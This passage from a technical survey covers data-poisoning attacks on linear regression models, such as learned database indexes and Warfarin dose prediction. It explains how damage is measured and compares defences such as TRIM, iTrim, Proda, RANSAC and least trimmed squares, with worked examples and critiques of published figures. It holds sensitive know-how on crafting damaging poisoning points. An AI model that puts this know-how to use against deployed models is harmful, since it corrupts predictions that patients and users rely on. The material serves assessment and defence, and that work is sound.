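An attacker who wants to leave the other weights almost unchanged has to optimise a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials, which is harder. Li and colleagues approximate this problem with a sequence of convex problems and report finding the global optimum in their numerical examples. Neither result covers an attacker who chooses several different points together or one who wants to raise the overall MSE.

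### Why database indexes are easier

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) presented the first attack on the regressions inside database indexes. These learned indexes use regression to predict a record's position, then search around it for the exact one, so a larger prediction error means a longer search.

Their attack tests the unoccupied positions next to existing keys, inserts a key at the most damaging one and repeats. It raised the regression's MSE by up to 100 times, and they estimate that the index might then have to read up to ten times as many memory locations. Sato and colleagues measured lookup times directly and found a smaller effect, with lookups up to 1.6 times slower when the inserted keys amounted to 20% of the original ones.

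For one key, this attack is optimal by the theorem described earlier. For several keys, Sato and colleagues showed that every inserted key in an optimal attack must be next to an existing key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other inserted keys. For two insertions into the earlier seven-key example, this leaves at most 91 of the 465 possible pairs of free positions to check. The number of candidates still grows too quickly to check them all for large attacks.

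An assessor can calculate an upper limit on the damage because the attacker maximises the same loss that the learner minimises, the MSE on all the keys, including the inserted ones. For any set of keys, the refitted line's loss is no higher than any other line's, so the assessor can pick a slope, find the most damaging insertions against it, and use the resulting loss as an upper limit. If inserted keys may coincide with existing ones, the worst case for a fixed slope either puts them all on one key or divides them between the two ends of the list. With so few cases to check, the assessor can quickly find the slope that gives the lowest limit.

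Across 3,000 cases, this limit averaged 1.03 times the MSE from the greedy attack and never exceeded 1.25 times. Someone assessing such an index can therefore run an attack that takes little compute and know how much worse the true maximum could be.

The argument doesn't work for an attacker who maximises clean MSE. The learner's refit minimises the loss on clean and poisoned points together, so another line can have a lower clean MSE. An upper limit on that line's clean MSE therefore doesn't limit the refit's. This difference between the attacker's and learner's objectives is one reason why good upper limits are much harder to obtain for ordinary poisoned regressions.

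### When a solver is worth the cost

A local solver is worth using when the regression has a few hundred training points, a smooth loss and an explicit set of zero-gradient equations. One run of the full method of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues on an ordinary laptop took 18 to 23 minutes for the complete house data and 34 to 44 minutes for the Warfarin data, which is short enough for a single assessment. The earlier batch method took roughly 65% to 85% as long, so an assessor who has time to run it can usually run the stronger method instead.

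The solving time depends heavily on the number of weights. With only five of its 38 categorical features, the Warfarin regression took about a minute at an α of 20% instead of 43 minutes, and the test MSE after the attack was the same to four decimal places. A reduced model is therefore useful for trying out settings, but the final test should use the learner's actual model.

Gradient ascent is the better choice when the training set is large or the learner's procedure is hard to express as equations. LASSO, for example, needs extra constraints because its penalty has a kink at zero, and a learner who re-chooses λ by cross-validation adds further fits to the problem. With gradient ascent, the attacker can refit such a model after every step and measure the actual damage, even if the gradient is only approximate.

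Simpler attacks are worth trying before either method. In the settings that Cinà and colleagues considered, their heuristic for linear classifiers matched or beat bilevel attacks with much less computation. An assessor can pass the best points from a simple attack or from gradient ascent to the solver, then keep whichever attack does more damage after the model is refitted.

A global solver is rarely worth running on a full ridge regression at present. It may help on a model with one or two features, where it can show whether local methods miss a much stronger attack.

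## Measuring the damage

Reporting an attack's effect requires the MSE of the clean and poisoned models on the same clean test points, and the numbers of clean and poisoning points in the training set. Published figures often omit one of these or combine the two errors into a ratio, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the attack did.

### Which points to test on

The error on clean training points usually slightly underestimates the error on test points. In the house-price experiments by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, the full attack at an α of 4% produced an MSE of 0.0110 on the clean training points and 0.0125 on test points, a gap of 13%. At an α of 20%, the gap was only 5%. On the Warfarin data, the gap ranged from 1% to 6%.

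An error computed over data that includes the poisoning points is much less useful. In the ten-point example, adding the harmless point (0, 1) gives an MSE of 0.091 over all eleven training points, while adding the damaging point (1, 1) gives only 0.035.

Poisoning points in the test data can even make the poisoned model look better than the clean one. Suppose the learner tests on eleven new points, ten on the clean line and one at (1, 1). The clean slope of 0.3 has an MSE of 0.045 on these points and the poisoned slope of 0.444 has an MSE of 0.035, so a learner who compared the two would keep the poisoned model.

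### Differences and ratios

Jagielski and colleagues report that their attack raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model, but they don't name the dataset or the type of regression for that result. The highest MSE in their tables is 0.369, for LASSO on house prices. This corresponds to a typical error of 61% of the response's range, which is disastrous. If the ratio comes from that attack, the clean MSE was about 0.0024. But an attack that raised the MSE from 0.000001 to 0.0001557 would have the same ratio and a typical error of just over 1% of the range.

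Squared errors also grow by a larger ratio than the errors themselves. Müller and colleagues found that adding 4% poisoning points doubled the MSE of most regressions they tested, from around 0.003. The typical error therefore rose from about 5.5% of the range to 7.7%.

The difference between the two MSEs avoids this problem but depends on the units of the response. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues remove the units by dividing the test MSE by the average squared test response, but their measure still depends on where zero lies on the response scale. Suppose rents average 1,500 with a standard deviation of 500, and a model's typical error is 200. Their measure is 0.016 for the original rents, but 0.032 if the learner first rescales them so that 500 becomes 0 and 2,500 becomes 1. Dividing by the variance of the test responses instead gives 0.16 in both cases. A value of 1 then means that the model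 does no better than always predicting the average test response.

### Why badly fitted data seem to suffer less

Attacks on the loan data produced smaller increases than attacks on the other datasets, which the one-point formula helps to explain. By that formula, scatter in the clean points doesn't change the damage if the fitted line stays the same, so in the ten-point example the poisoning point (1, 1) always adds 0.0080 to the clean MSE. That multiplies a clean MSE of 0.0001 by 81, but a clean MSE of 0.01 by only 1.8.

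The absolute damage can also be smaller when a linear model explains little of the response, because the model then predicts something close to the average for every point. If the average is 0.5, no permitted response is much more than 0.5 away from the prediction. A model that fits well may predict values near 0 and 1, where a poisoning point can have a residual close to 1. For a given leverage, halving the residual cuts the damage to a quarter. This agrees with Jagielski and colleagues' explanation for the loan data.

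A small relative increase is therefore poor evidence that a regression is robust. The model may simply have had little accuracy to lose.

### Why figures from different papers don't compare

At a stated poisoning rate of 20% against ridge regression on the Warfarin data, Wen and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.134 for the 2018 gradient attack, while Guedes-Ayala and colleagues measured 0.026 for their solver attack. On house prices, the figures were 0.070 and 0.030. An earlier and slightly weaker version of the solver attack beat gradient descent in almost all direct comparisons, even though these figures make the solver attack look much weaker.

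The two papers differ in several ways that affect the MSE:

- Guedes-Ayala and colleagues trained on 300 clean points and tested on 500 held-out ones, while Wen and colleagues split the data into equal thirds and appear to have measured the error on the training set.
- The solver attack held the responses fixed.
- The "20%" is probably α in the solver paper and a share of the whole training set in the other.

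Even the data differ between papers that use the same source. After preparation, the Warfarin data had 167 feature columns in the 2018 study, 204 in Wen and colleagues' version and 177 in Müller and colleagues' version.

Rescaling the response also affects the MSE. If one unusual listing extends the range of rents from 500–2,500 to 500–4,500, an error of 200 falls from 0.1 to 0.05 after rescaling, and the MSE falls to a quarter. Two researchers who draw different samples from the same records can therefore report different MSEs for equally large errors in rent. To make their results comparable, they can also report the typical error in the original units.

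The size of the attack needs the same care, because papers use α for different things. In the 2018 paper, α is p/n, and the paper also misprints the poisoning rate. Wen and colleagues use α for the poisoning rate, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use it for the weight an attacker gives to damage over concealment. For copies of (1, 1) in data spread like the ten-point example, an α of 20% in the 2018 paper's sense raises the clean MSE by 0.022, and a poisoning rate of 20% raises it by 0.029, a third more.

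### From MSE to doses

An MSE on a rescaled response means little to a doctor, so Jagielski and colleagues translated their results into weekly doses of Warfarin. They poisoned models that predict a patient's dose from demographic, genetic and medical information, and calculated how much the predicted doses changed. With about 467 real patients in the training data, a 20% poisoning rate means adding roughly 117 false ones.

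Their table lists quantiles of the percentage change at that rate. Rearranged by the share of patients affected, it reads:

| Share of patients | Change with ridge, at least | Change with LASSO, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The median change was 151% for ridge regression and 139% for LASSO. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the paper reports a change of 75% for half of the patients. This figure is presumably also a median, and the paper does not name the model.

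The paper's introduction describes the LASSO results differently from the table. It says that the doses of 75% of patients changed by an average of 93.49%, but in the table 93.49% is the smallest change among those patients, so the average must be higher. Even if every patient had only the minimum change for their band, the average among the 75% would be 170%. The introduction also says the 359% change applies to a tenth of "these patients", while the table implies a tenth of all patients.

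The baseline for these changes is also unclear. The text describes the starting doses as predictions from the unpoisoned models. But the table has a single column of starting doses for both ridge and LASSO, with a median of exactly 30 mg a week, which suggests that they are the patients' actual doses. If so, the percentages include the error that the models would have made without an attack. That error is not negligible, since the clean models of Müller and colleagues were off by about 8.5 on average, which is 28% of a 30 mg dose if their figures are also in milligrams a week. The 2018 table doesn't give the same quantiles for the clean models, so readers can't subtract this error.

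Percentages also exaggerate changes to small doses. An extra 20 mg a week is a 129% increase for a patient at the tenth percentile, who takes 15.5 mg, and a 38% increase for one at the ninetieth, who takes 52.5 mg.

Doctors would probably notice changes this large. A dose can't fall by more than 100% without becoming negative, so a change of 139% means that the model recommends either 2.4 times the original dose or an impossible one. For a patient on 30 mg, the higher dose would be 72 mg, well above the ninetieth percentile. The simulation is good evidence that an attacker can make such a model useless, but weaker evidence that patients would receive the wrong doses, because a doctor would have to accept these recommendations.

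### An attack the size of one contributor

Müller and colleagues tested a smaller attack on Warfarin dosing that would be harder to notice. They added 2% poisoning points, about as much data as the average contributor to the dataset had supplied. The 8% attack in the 2018 study would take about five average contributors working together, and the 20% attack about twelve.

Their attacker also knows much less. It uses *Flip*, the response-flipping attack described earlier, which needs only a substitute dataset and the permitted range of responses.

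Across seven regression methods, the median of the average absolute errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07. The paper's abstract instead reports that the mean squared error rose to 150% of its original value. Neither figure can be converted into the other without knowing how the errors are distributed.

The paper also counts the patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the correct one, which it calls an acceptable dose. For the median method, the attack reduced the number of acceptable doses by 21%, leaving 79 for every 100 there would have been without it. For ridge regression and LASSO, the fall was 22%. Huber regression, which penalises large residuals less heavily than least squares does, had almost the same average error as before, and its number of acceptable doses rose by 1%.

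This count is more informative than the MSE because it uses a threshold that matters for treatment. Too much Warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so two models with the same MSE could differ in how many patients they put at risk. An assessor can use a similar measure for other regressions, such as the share of flats whose predicted rent is within 10% of the true rent.

Müller and colleagues repeated the attack on 26 datasets with up to 10% poisoning points. They set aside a quarter of each dataset for the attacker and divided the rest into training and test data. The learner re-tuned its settings on each poisoned training set, which is more realistic than keeping the λ chosen on clean data. The average error grew roughly in proportion to the number of poisoning points for five of the seven methods. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which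 are both designed to resist outliers.

### Attacks built on substitute data

The 2018 study also tested how well its own attacks work without the training data. Jagielski and colleagues designed poisoning points against a substitute dataset, added them to the real training data and refitted the model. They then divided the resulting MSE by the MSE from the original attack. A ratio of 1 means that the attacker lost nothing by using substitute data. The averages over five runs were:

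| Data | Gradient attack, LASSO | Gradient attack, ridge | *StatP*, LASSO | *StatP*, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Even the lowest ratio, 0.48, can correspond to a large increase in error. Elsewhere in the paper, the gradient attack on ridge regression for house prices raises the MSE to 60 times its clean value. If the ratio refers to an attack of the same size, the version built on substitute data still raised the MSE about 29-fold.

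The ratios above 1 are more surprising, because an attacker who knows the training data could have used the same points. Small differences may be due to chance, or may arise because the attacker chose points using one set of clean data and the researchers measured the damage on another. But a ratio of 1.78 suggests that the original search stopped far short of the worst attack. If a better search could have found the transferred points, the original attack reached at most 56% of the achievable MSE. An assessor who has a substitute dataset should therefore try attacks built on it even when modelling a white-box attacker.

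These tests probably overstate the damage a black-box attacker could do. Müller and colleagues drew the substitute records at random from the same dataset as the training records, and the attacker in the 2018 study knew the learner's features and algorithm. A real attacker might have records from another hospital, which has different patients and records their data differently. Neither study measured how much that would weaken the attack.

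### Attacks on regressions in use

All the figures above come from simulations on public datasets, and none of the five studies documents an attack on a regression model in use. Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has already occurred in real life, but the two works they cite for this are research papers, one on malware detection and the other on neural networks. Researchers also carried out the practical demonstrations that Jagielski and colleagues list, which targeted spam filters, worm detection and several other systems.

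The five papers study methods, not incidents, so they can't establish that no such attack has happened. A real attack could also be hard to recognise, because a model's error may rise when the world has changed since the learner collected the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their datasets at random instead of by date to keep this effect out of their measurements. The operator of a live system can't remove it so easily, and to tell an attack from ordinary change would have to refit the model without the suspect records and compare the two versions on recent, independently verified cases.

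## Training a regression that discounts poisoned points

A learner that expects poisoning can give suspicious points less weight when fitting the regression, or leave them out. Most methods judge a point by its residual, because harmful points tend to lie far from the clean line. But the learner can only calculate residuals from a fit that the poisoned points may already have moved, and a large enough attack can make honest points look like the outliers.

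### Huber loss

Huber loss treats small residuals as least squares does and penalises large ones less. With a threshold δ, a residual r adds

r² if |r| ≤ δ, and 2δ|r| − δ² otherwise.

A point's influence on the fitted weights therefore stops growing once its residual reaches δ. In the ten-point example with δ = 0.1, the poisoning point (1, 1) moves the slope from 0.3 to only 0.326, whereas under least squares it moves the slope to 0.444.

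The cap also applies to honest points. Their combined pull is at most 0.55, which is 0.1 times the sum of their features, while each copy of (1, 1) can add a pull of 0.1. Five copies move the slope to 0.482, still much better than the 0.695 of least squares. With a sixth, the copies' combined pull exceeds that of the honest points, and the slope jumps to 0.909, while least squares would give 0.726.

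Huber loss also has two weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. It limits the effect of a point's residual but not of its features, so high-leverage points keep their extra influence. It also gives full weight to any point whose residual is below δ. Jagielski and colleagues attribute Huber's poor results to this second weakness, because their attacks produce points that resemble honest data. The points resemble honest data more in their residuals than in their values, since many of their responses are at the ends of the range. With hundreds of features, however, the model can fit even these points with small residuals.

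### RANSAC

RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, fits the model to a small random sample and counts how many of the other points lie within a set distance of it. After many samples, the learner keeps the model with the highest count. In the ten-point example with five copies of (1, 1), a sample of one honest point gives a slope of 0.3, which fits all ten honest points exactly. A sample of one poisoning point gives a slope of 1, which fits the five copies and hardly anything else, so RANSAC recovers the clean line.

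This depends on drawing a sample with no poisoned points, which becomes unlikely when the model has many features. The house-price model has 275 features, so the learner needs at least 276 points to determine all its weights by least squares. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the chance that 276 random points are all unpoisoned is 0.8²⁷⁶, or about 2 in 10²⁷. A sample of 25 points would be unpoisoned about once in 265 draws, but it would give little information about the weights of 275 features.

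An attacker can also place poisoning points just inside the permitted distance from the clean line. RANSAC then counts them as consistent with the model, and they influence the final fit as much as clean points do.

### Rejection on negative impact

Rejection on negative impact (RONI) comes from spam filtering. The learner trains models with and without each point, compares them on a small validation sample, and rejects the point if it makes predictions noticeably worse. According to Jagielski and colleagues, this had some success with spam because a single email containing every word in the dictionary can noticeably worsen the filter.

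In regression, each poisoning point usually does too little damage for this test to detect. For 1,000 clean points spread like those in the ten-point example, one copy of (1, 1) raises the clean MSE by about 0.0000013, while 250 copies raise it by 0.029. The validation sample may also contain poisoning points, which can make a harmful point look helpful.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM that looks for the n points that fit a regression best and ignores the other p. Checking every possible set of n points would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between choosing points and fitting the model:

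1. Pick n of the n + p training points at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every training point, including those left out.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit the regression to these points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss on the kept points stops changing.

Neither step can increase this loss, called the trimmed loss, because the learner first picks the n points with the lowest loss under the current weights and then the weights with the lowest loss on those points. There are only finitely many sets of n points, so the procedure must stop. In the 2018 experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

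The ten-point example is easier to follow if the learner starts from a fit to all the points instead of a random sample. With one added point at (1, 1), the first slope is 0.444. The poisoning point has a residual of 0.556 and the honest points have residuals of at most 0.144, so TRIM drops the poisoning point and the slope returns to 0.300. With two or three copies of the poisoning point, TRIM also drops them all and the slope returns to 0.300. With four copies, TRIM first drops the honest point at x = 1 and three of the copies, then corrects this in the next round.

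With five copies it fails:

| Round | Points used in the fit | Slope | MSE on those points | Clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All 15 | 0.695 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| 1 | Honest points up to x = 0.7, three copies | 0.777 | 0.047 | 0.088 |
| 2 | Honest points up to x = 0.5, five copies | 0.931 | 0.024 | 0.153 |
| 3 | The same as in round 2 | 0.931 | 0.024 | 0.153 |

In the first fit, each copy has a residual of 0.305, while the honest points at x = 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 have residuals between 0.316 and 0.395. TRIM drops these three honest points and two of the five copies. The next fit is closer to the copies, so TRIM keeps all five copies and drops two more honest points. The error on the kept points falls in every round, but the clean MSE rises to more than 2.5 times what it would be with no defence.

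A slope of 0.300 would have given a trimmed loss of zero, since the ten honest points fit it exactly. TRIM stops at 0.931 because neither reselecting the points nor refitting the slope improves the result. Like the attacker's gradient search, it has found a local optimum.

Of the 3,003 possible starting sets of ten points from the fifteen, about 47% lead TRIM back to 0.300 and the rest lead to 0.931. If the learner runs TRIM from ten random starts and keeps the result with the lowest trimmed loss, it will miss the clean line less than 1% of the time.

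### What TRIM's theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the model with the lowest possible trimmed loss. It requires that p be smaller than n but makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the points. With α = p/n, it guarantees that there are at least (1 − α)n clean points on which this model's MSE is at most

L/(1 − α),

where L is the loss of the clean model on the clean data, including any penalty on large weights.

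The proof starts with the n clean points. They are one of the sets the learner could have kept, so the lowest trimmed loss cannot exceed L. At most αn of the points in the best set are poisoned, which leaves at least (1 − α)n clean ones. The total squared error of these clean points is at most the total for the whole set, and dividing that total by (1 − α)n instead of n gives the factor 1/(1 − α).

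The theorem does not cover the model that TRIM returns if TRIM stops at a local optimum. In the example with five copies, L is zero, so the model with the lowest trimmed loss must fit at least five honest points exactly, but the slope of 0.931 fits none. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the lowest trimmed loss, and rely on experiments to show that TRIM gets close.

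The theorem also leaves up to αn clean points unprotected, and an attacker can concentrate the damage on them. Suppose a model predicts rent from neighbourhood alone. Eight real flats in one neighbourhood all rent for 0.5 on the rescaled range, and two in another rent for 0.29 and 0.31. The attacker adds two false flats to the second neighbourhood, both with a rent of 1. The learner knows that two records are false and keeps the ten points that fit best.

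Dropping the two honest flats in the second neighbourhood gives the lowest trimmed loss, because their rents differ slightly while the false ones are identical. The model then predicts a rent of 1 there. The theorem holds, since the model predicts the eight other flats perfectly, but the clean MSE is 0.098. Ordinary least squares would have averaged the four rents, giving a clean MSE of 0.025. More random starts would not help, because this fit already has the lowest trimmed loss.

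Jagielski and colleagues argue informally that if α is small, the error on the protected points should be close to the error on all the clean data. They conclude that poisoning can multiply the MSE by at most about 1.25 when α is 20%. For the 20% poisoning rate in their experiments, α is 25% and the factor is 1.33. In the rent example, α is 20%, but the clean MSE rises from 0.00002 to 0.098. The argument works only if the unprotected points resemble the protected ones.

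An older estimator, least trimmed squares, is based on the same quantity that TRIM tries to minimise, and statisticians have proved a different kind of guarantee for it.

### The 2018 comparison

TRIM did far better than the other defences in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues. They ran each defence against the strongest gradient attack they had found for that model and dataset. For ridge regression on house prices, the results were:

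| Defence | MSE relative to the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 times |
| Huber loss | 198 times |
| RONI | 71 times |
| RANSAC | 4.66 times |
| TRIM | Within 1% |

Huber loss was therefore 3.28 times worse than no defence. The paper reports tuning Huber's threshold but doesn't mention its penalty on large weights, so weaker regularisation than in the ridge model may explain part of the gap. RANSAC did relatively well in this case, but elsewhere in the study its MSE was up to 75 times that of TRIM.

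For ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's MSE was at most 1% higher than the clean model's on all three datasets. For LASSO on house prices it was 6.42% lower, presumably because TRIM also removed some unhelpful clean points. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber loss and 15.69 for RONI.

The experiment favoured TRIM in two ways. The learner knew exactly how many points were poisoned, and the attacker had designed those points to harm an undefended model. An attacker who expected TRIM would choose different ones.

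*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) reports a third problem, which is in the published code. The program placed the poisoning points after the clean ones and then started TRIM from the first n rows. Those rows were exactly the clean data, so TRIM began with the clean model, whereas the TRIM paper describes a random start. In the example with five copies, TRIM would start from the clean rows with a slope of 0.300 and keep that slope.

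Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows and repeated the test with a version of the same attack. TRIM's average MSE on house prices was 38% or 70% lower than that of an undefended ridge regression, depending on how the attack set its starting responses. It was only 1% or 2% lower on the loan data, and 7% or 32% higher on a simulated dataset for spotting suspicious radio transmitters. TRIM still helped in most cases, but the claim that it almost completely removes the damage comes from experiments in which it may have started with the unpoisoned points already selected.

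### Guessing the number of poisoning points

TRIM requires p as an input, but a learner rarely knows it in practice. Müller and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by adding 4% poisoning points to three datasets and running TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The test error was lowest at 4% and rose when the guess was higher or lower.

If the learner underestimates the number of poisoning points, TRIM has to keep some of them. In the ten-point example with two copies of (1, 1), a learner that expects only one poisoning point drops one copy and keeps the other. The fit is then the same as if the attacker had added a single point.

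If the guess is too high, TRIM discards clean points, starting with those that fit worst. Some of these are useful because they are unusual. For instance, ridge regression shrinks the weight of a neighbourhood with few flats, which leaves those flats with large residuals. TRIM would tend to remove them first, and the model would lose most of its information about that neighbourhood.

Müller and colleagues propose a variant, *iTrim*, that estimates the number of poisoning points from the data. The learner runs TRIM with increasing guesses and records the training error for each. Removing poisoning points lowers the error sharply, but once they are gone, removing more points lowers it only slowly. *iTrim* picks the first guess whose error differs from that of the previous guess by less than 0.001.

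With two copies of (1, 1), the training MSE is 0.054 if the learner drops no points, 0.035 if it drops one, and zero if it drops two or three. The error first stops changing at three, so *iTrim* drops three points, one more than necessary. The rule generally overshoots by one step, which discards a few honest points.

The learner still has to set an upper limit on the poisoning rate and a threshold for the change in error. Müller and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well across 26 datasets. *iTrim* had lower test error throughout than a TRIM learner that always assumed 14% poisoning, and its advantage was greatest when the real rate was well below 14%. On the Warfarin data with 2% poisoning, *iTrim* reduced the median of the average dose errors to 8.51, almost the same as without an attack. Huber regression without *iTrim* did about as well on the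 same data.

All of these tests used *Flip*, an easy case for *iTrim* because the poisoning points have very large residuals. By default, *iTrim*'s guesses are 2.8 percentage points apart. If each poisoning point had a residual of only 0.15, removing the first batch would lower the training MSE by about 0.0006. This is below the threshold, so *iTrim* would stop there even if the attacker had added far more points.

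### Many small random groups

Wen and colleagues propose *Proda*, a defence that resembles TRIM with many small random starts and one refit after each. The learner draws many random groups of γ points and fits a regression to each. For every fit, it takes the n training points closest to it, refits the model to them and records the error. It keeps the set of n points with the lowest error.

The learner draws enough groups to make it almost certain that at least one contains only honest points. If the poisoning rate is q, a group is clean with probability (1 − q)^γ. To keep the chance of having no clean group below 0.00001, the number of groups β must satisfy

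(1 − (1 − q)^γ)^β < 0.00001.

In the example with five copies, q is one third and a single point is enough to fit the slope. The learner needs 11 groups, and any group made up of an honest point gives a slope of 0.300. *Proda* therefore succeeds here, whereas TRIM failed when it started from all the points.

But the required number of groups grows exponentially with the group size γ, which must be at least the number of weights. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the learner needs 38 groups if γ is 6 and about 807,000 if γ is 50. For the full house-price model, γ would be at least 276 and the learner would need about 6 × 10²⁷ groups. RANSAC has the same problem. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the full model would need about 900,000 groups, so *Proda* might be practical for a large model if the learner could be confident that the attack was small.

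Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the first three to eight features of each dataset, citing limited computing power. They estimated average running times from the number of iterations instead of measuring them, and got 0.021 seconds for TRIM and up to two hours for *Proda* with the largest groups. They still present *Proda* as faster because TRIM could in theory go through an exponential number of sets.

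*Proda* also needs an estimate of the poisoning rate to set the number of groups and decide how many points to keep. When Wen and colleagues assumed a rate of 10% but the true rate was 20%, its MSE on house prices was 0.075, compared with 0.03 for clean data and 0.10 for an undefended model. On the Warfarin data, its MSE was 0.104, compared with 0.036 for clean data and 0.14 for an undefended model. Guessing half the true rate therefore lost most of the protection on the Warfarin data and much of it on house prices.

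Wen and colleagues found no comparable harm from guessing the poisoning rate too high, and advise learners to assume the highest realistic rate. This seems to contradict the results of Müller and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Wen and colleagues appear to have calculated the error on the points *Proda* kept, which tends to fall as the learner discards more of the badly fitting ones. On a bike-sharing dataset, they report errors around 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.015 for the clean model. An error that small means the kept points lie almost exactly on a plane, but it doesn't show that the model predicts new cases well. The test errors reported by Müller and colleagues are better evidence, and they suggest that a learner should guess somewhat high but not assume that doing so is harmless.

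### Weighting points by their neighbourhoods

Weerasinghe and colleagues use a different sign of poisoning, the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours in the training data. Their method needs neither residuals nor a guess at the number of poisoning points.

It starts from a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and the LID is about 1. If they are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the distance quadruples the number, and the LID is about 2. For a point whose k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to rₖ, the farthest being r_max, the estimate is

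LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/r_max)].

The learner then divides the average LID of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID. In the datasets that Weerasinghe and colleagues studied, this ratio tended to be higher for poisoning points, although the two groups overlapped. The learner rescales the ratios to values v between 0 and 1 and gives each point the weight

1 − √(2v − v²)

in an otherwise ordinary ridge regression. The point with the lowest ratio counts in full and the one with the highest counts for nothing. A point halfway between them has a weight of only 0.13, so the method also discounts many honest points. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that this severe rule usually worked better than gentler ones, and they suggest that linear regression data contain enough redundancy to make up for the loss.

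The formula implies that the method can miss isolated poisoning points and large clusters of them. Suppose a point has five neighbours at distances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. The two closest neighbours lower its LID to 0.8, and if its neighbours' LIDs average 3, the ratio is 3.7, which marks the point as suspicious. An isolated point with neighbours at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1 has an LID of 9.2 and, with the same neighbour average, a ratio of 0.3, so it would receive nearly full weight. A large cluster of poisoning points could also go undetected, because if all k neighbours of a poisoning point are poisoned too and have a similar LID, the ratio is close to 1.

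The method also relies on the attacker moving the features to unusual places. *Flip* leaves the features unchanged, and Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test the method against it.

They compared the defences on five datasets at poisoning rates of up to 20%. The table gives the change in average MSE relative to an undefended ridge regression, for an attack that starts from rounded responses:

| Dataset | Features | Huber loss | RANSAC | TRIM | Neighbourhood weights |
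|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | +100% | +53% | −38% | −67% |
| Radio transmitters | 111 | +29% | +20% | +32% | 0% |
| Loans | 88 | +22% | +33% | −2% | −12% |
| Electrical grid | 12 | −7% | −6% | −7% | −3% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −36% | −70% | −86% | −76% |

Huber loss and RANSAC worsened results on the three datasets with many features but helped on the two with few. This is consistent with the arithmetic of RANSAC's random samples and with Huber loss's failure on house prices in 2018. These older methods are worth testing for a regression with a dozen features.

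Neighbourhood weighting did better than TRIM on the three larger datasets and worse on the two smaller ones. When the attack used unrounded starting responses, TRIM was slightly better on house prices and neighbourhood weighting was better on the hardware data. Across both versions of the attack, neighbourhood weighting did better in six of the ten comparisons. A second version of the method often did better still, but it requires the learner to know in advance how the ratios of poisoned and honest points are distributed.

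Weerasinghe and colleagues say that the learner has no guaranteed clean data, but they chose the models' settings by cross-validation on clean data. A real learner would have to choose the number of neighbours and the ridge penalty using data that might be poisoned.

Their figures for the damage without a defence also conflict with the table. They report that the attack raised the undefended MSE on house prices by 25.6%. Undoing that increase completely would lower the MSE by only 20%, yet neighbourhood weighting lowered it by 67%. They also report that the defences perform about as well as plain ridge regression when there is no attack, so the defended models can't be much better than the clean one. Most likely, 25.6 is a multiple of the clean MSE, not a percentage.

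*Closing the BIG-LID* extends the use of LID to nonlinear regression and analyses the attack as a Stackelberg game.

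## Guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does

A proof can cover every attack within a stated budget, while an experiment can only test a defence against the attacks that someone ran. However, the proof requires assumptions about the clean data or a training procedure that reduces accuracy somewhat.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest poisoning rate at which an attacker who can choose any values can push the result arbitrarily far. Least squares and the mean both have a breakdown point of zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that the median has a breakdown point of 50%.

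Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, raises the breakdown point of a regression to as much as one half. The learner finds the model with the lowest trimmed loss, which TRIM only approximates. In the ten-point example, the clean slope of 0.300 has a trimmed loss of zero, so any slope that ties with it must also fit ten points exactly. With nine or fewer poisoning points, at least one of those ten is clean, and a line through the origin and a clean point has a slope of 0.300. The learner therefore recovers the clean line even when 9 of the 19 points are poisoned. With noisy data the attacker could move the fit, but only by a limited amount, because the kept points always include at least n − p clean ones, and a model far from all of these would have a higher trimmed loss than the clean model.

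A tenth poisoning point ends this protection. The attacker can copy the ten honest feature values and put the responses on the line y = x. The learner then receives ten points on each line, exactly as it would if the honest data lay on y = x and the attacker had added the points on y = 0.3x. A method that treats all points alike gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason why estimation becomes impossible once half the samples are corrupt. To tell the two cases apart, the learner would need other information, such as a few verified records.

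A breakdown point of one half also requires that any n − p honest points determine every weight, and categorical features often violate this. In the earlier rent example, two of the ten honest flats were in the second neighbourhood, and two false flats there were enough to set its predicted rent, so that regression breaks down at a poisoning rate of 17%. No other method could reliably do better, because half the records from that neighbourhood were false and records from elsewhere contained no information about it.

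Below the breakdown point, the error is finite but may still be large. An assessor who has already limited every value to a range needs a bound on how large the error can be.

### Why learners can't search exactly

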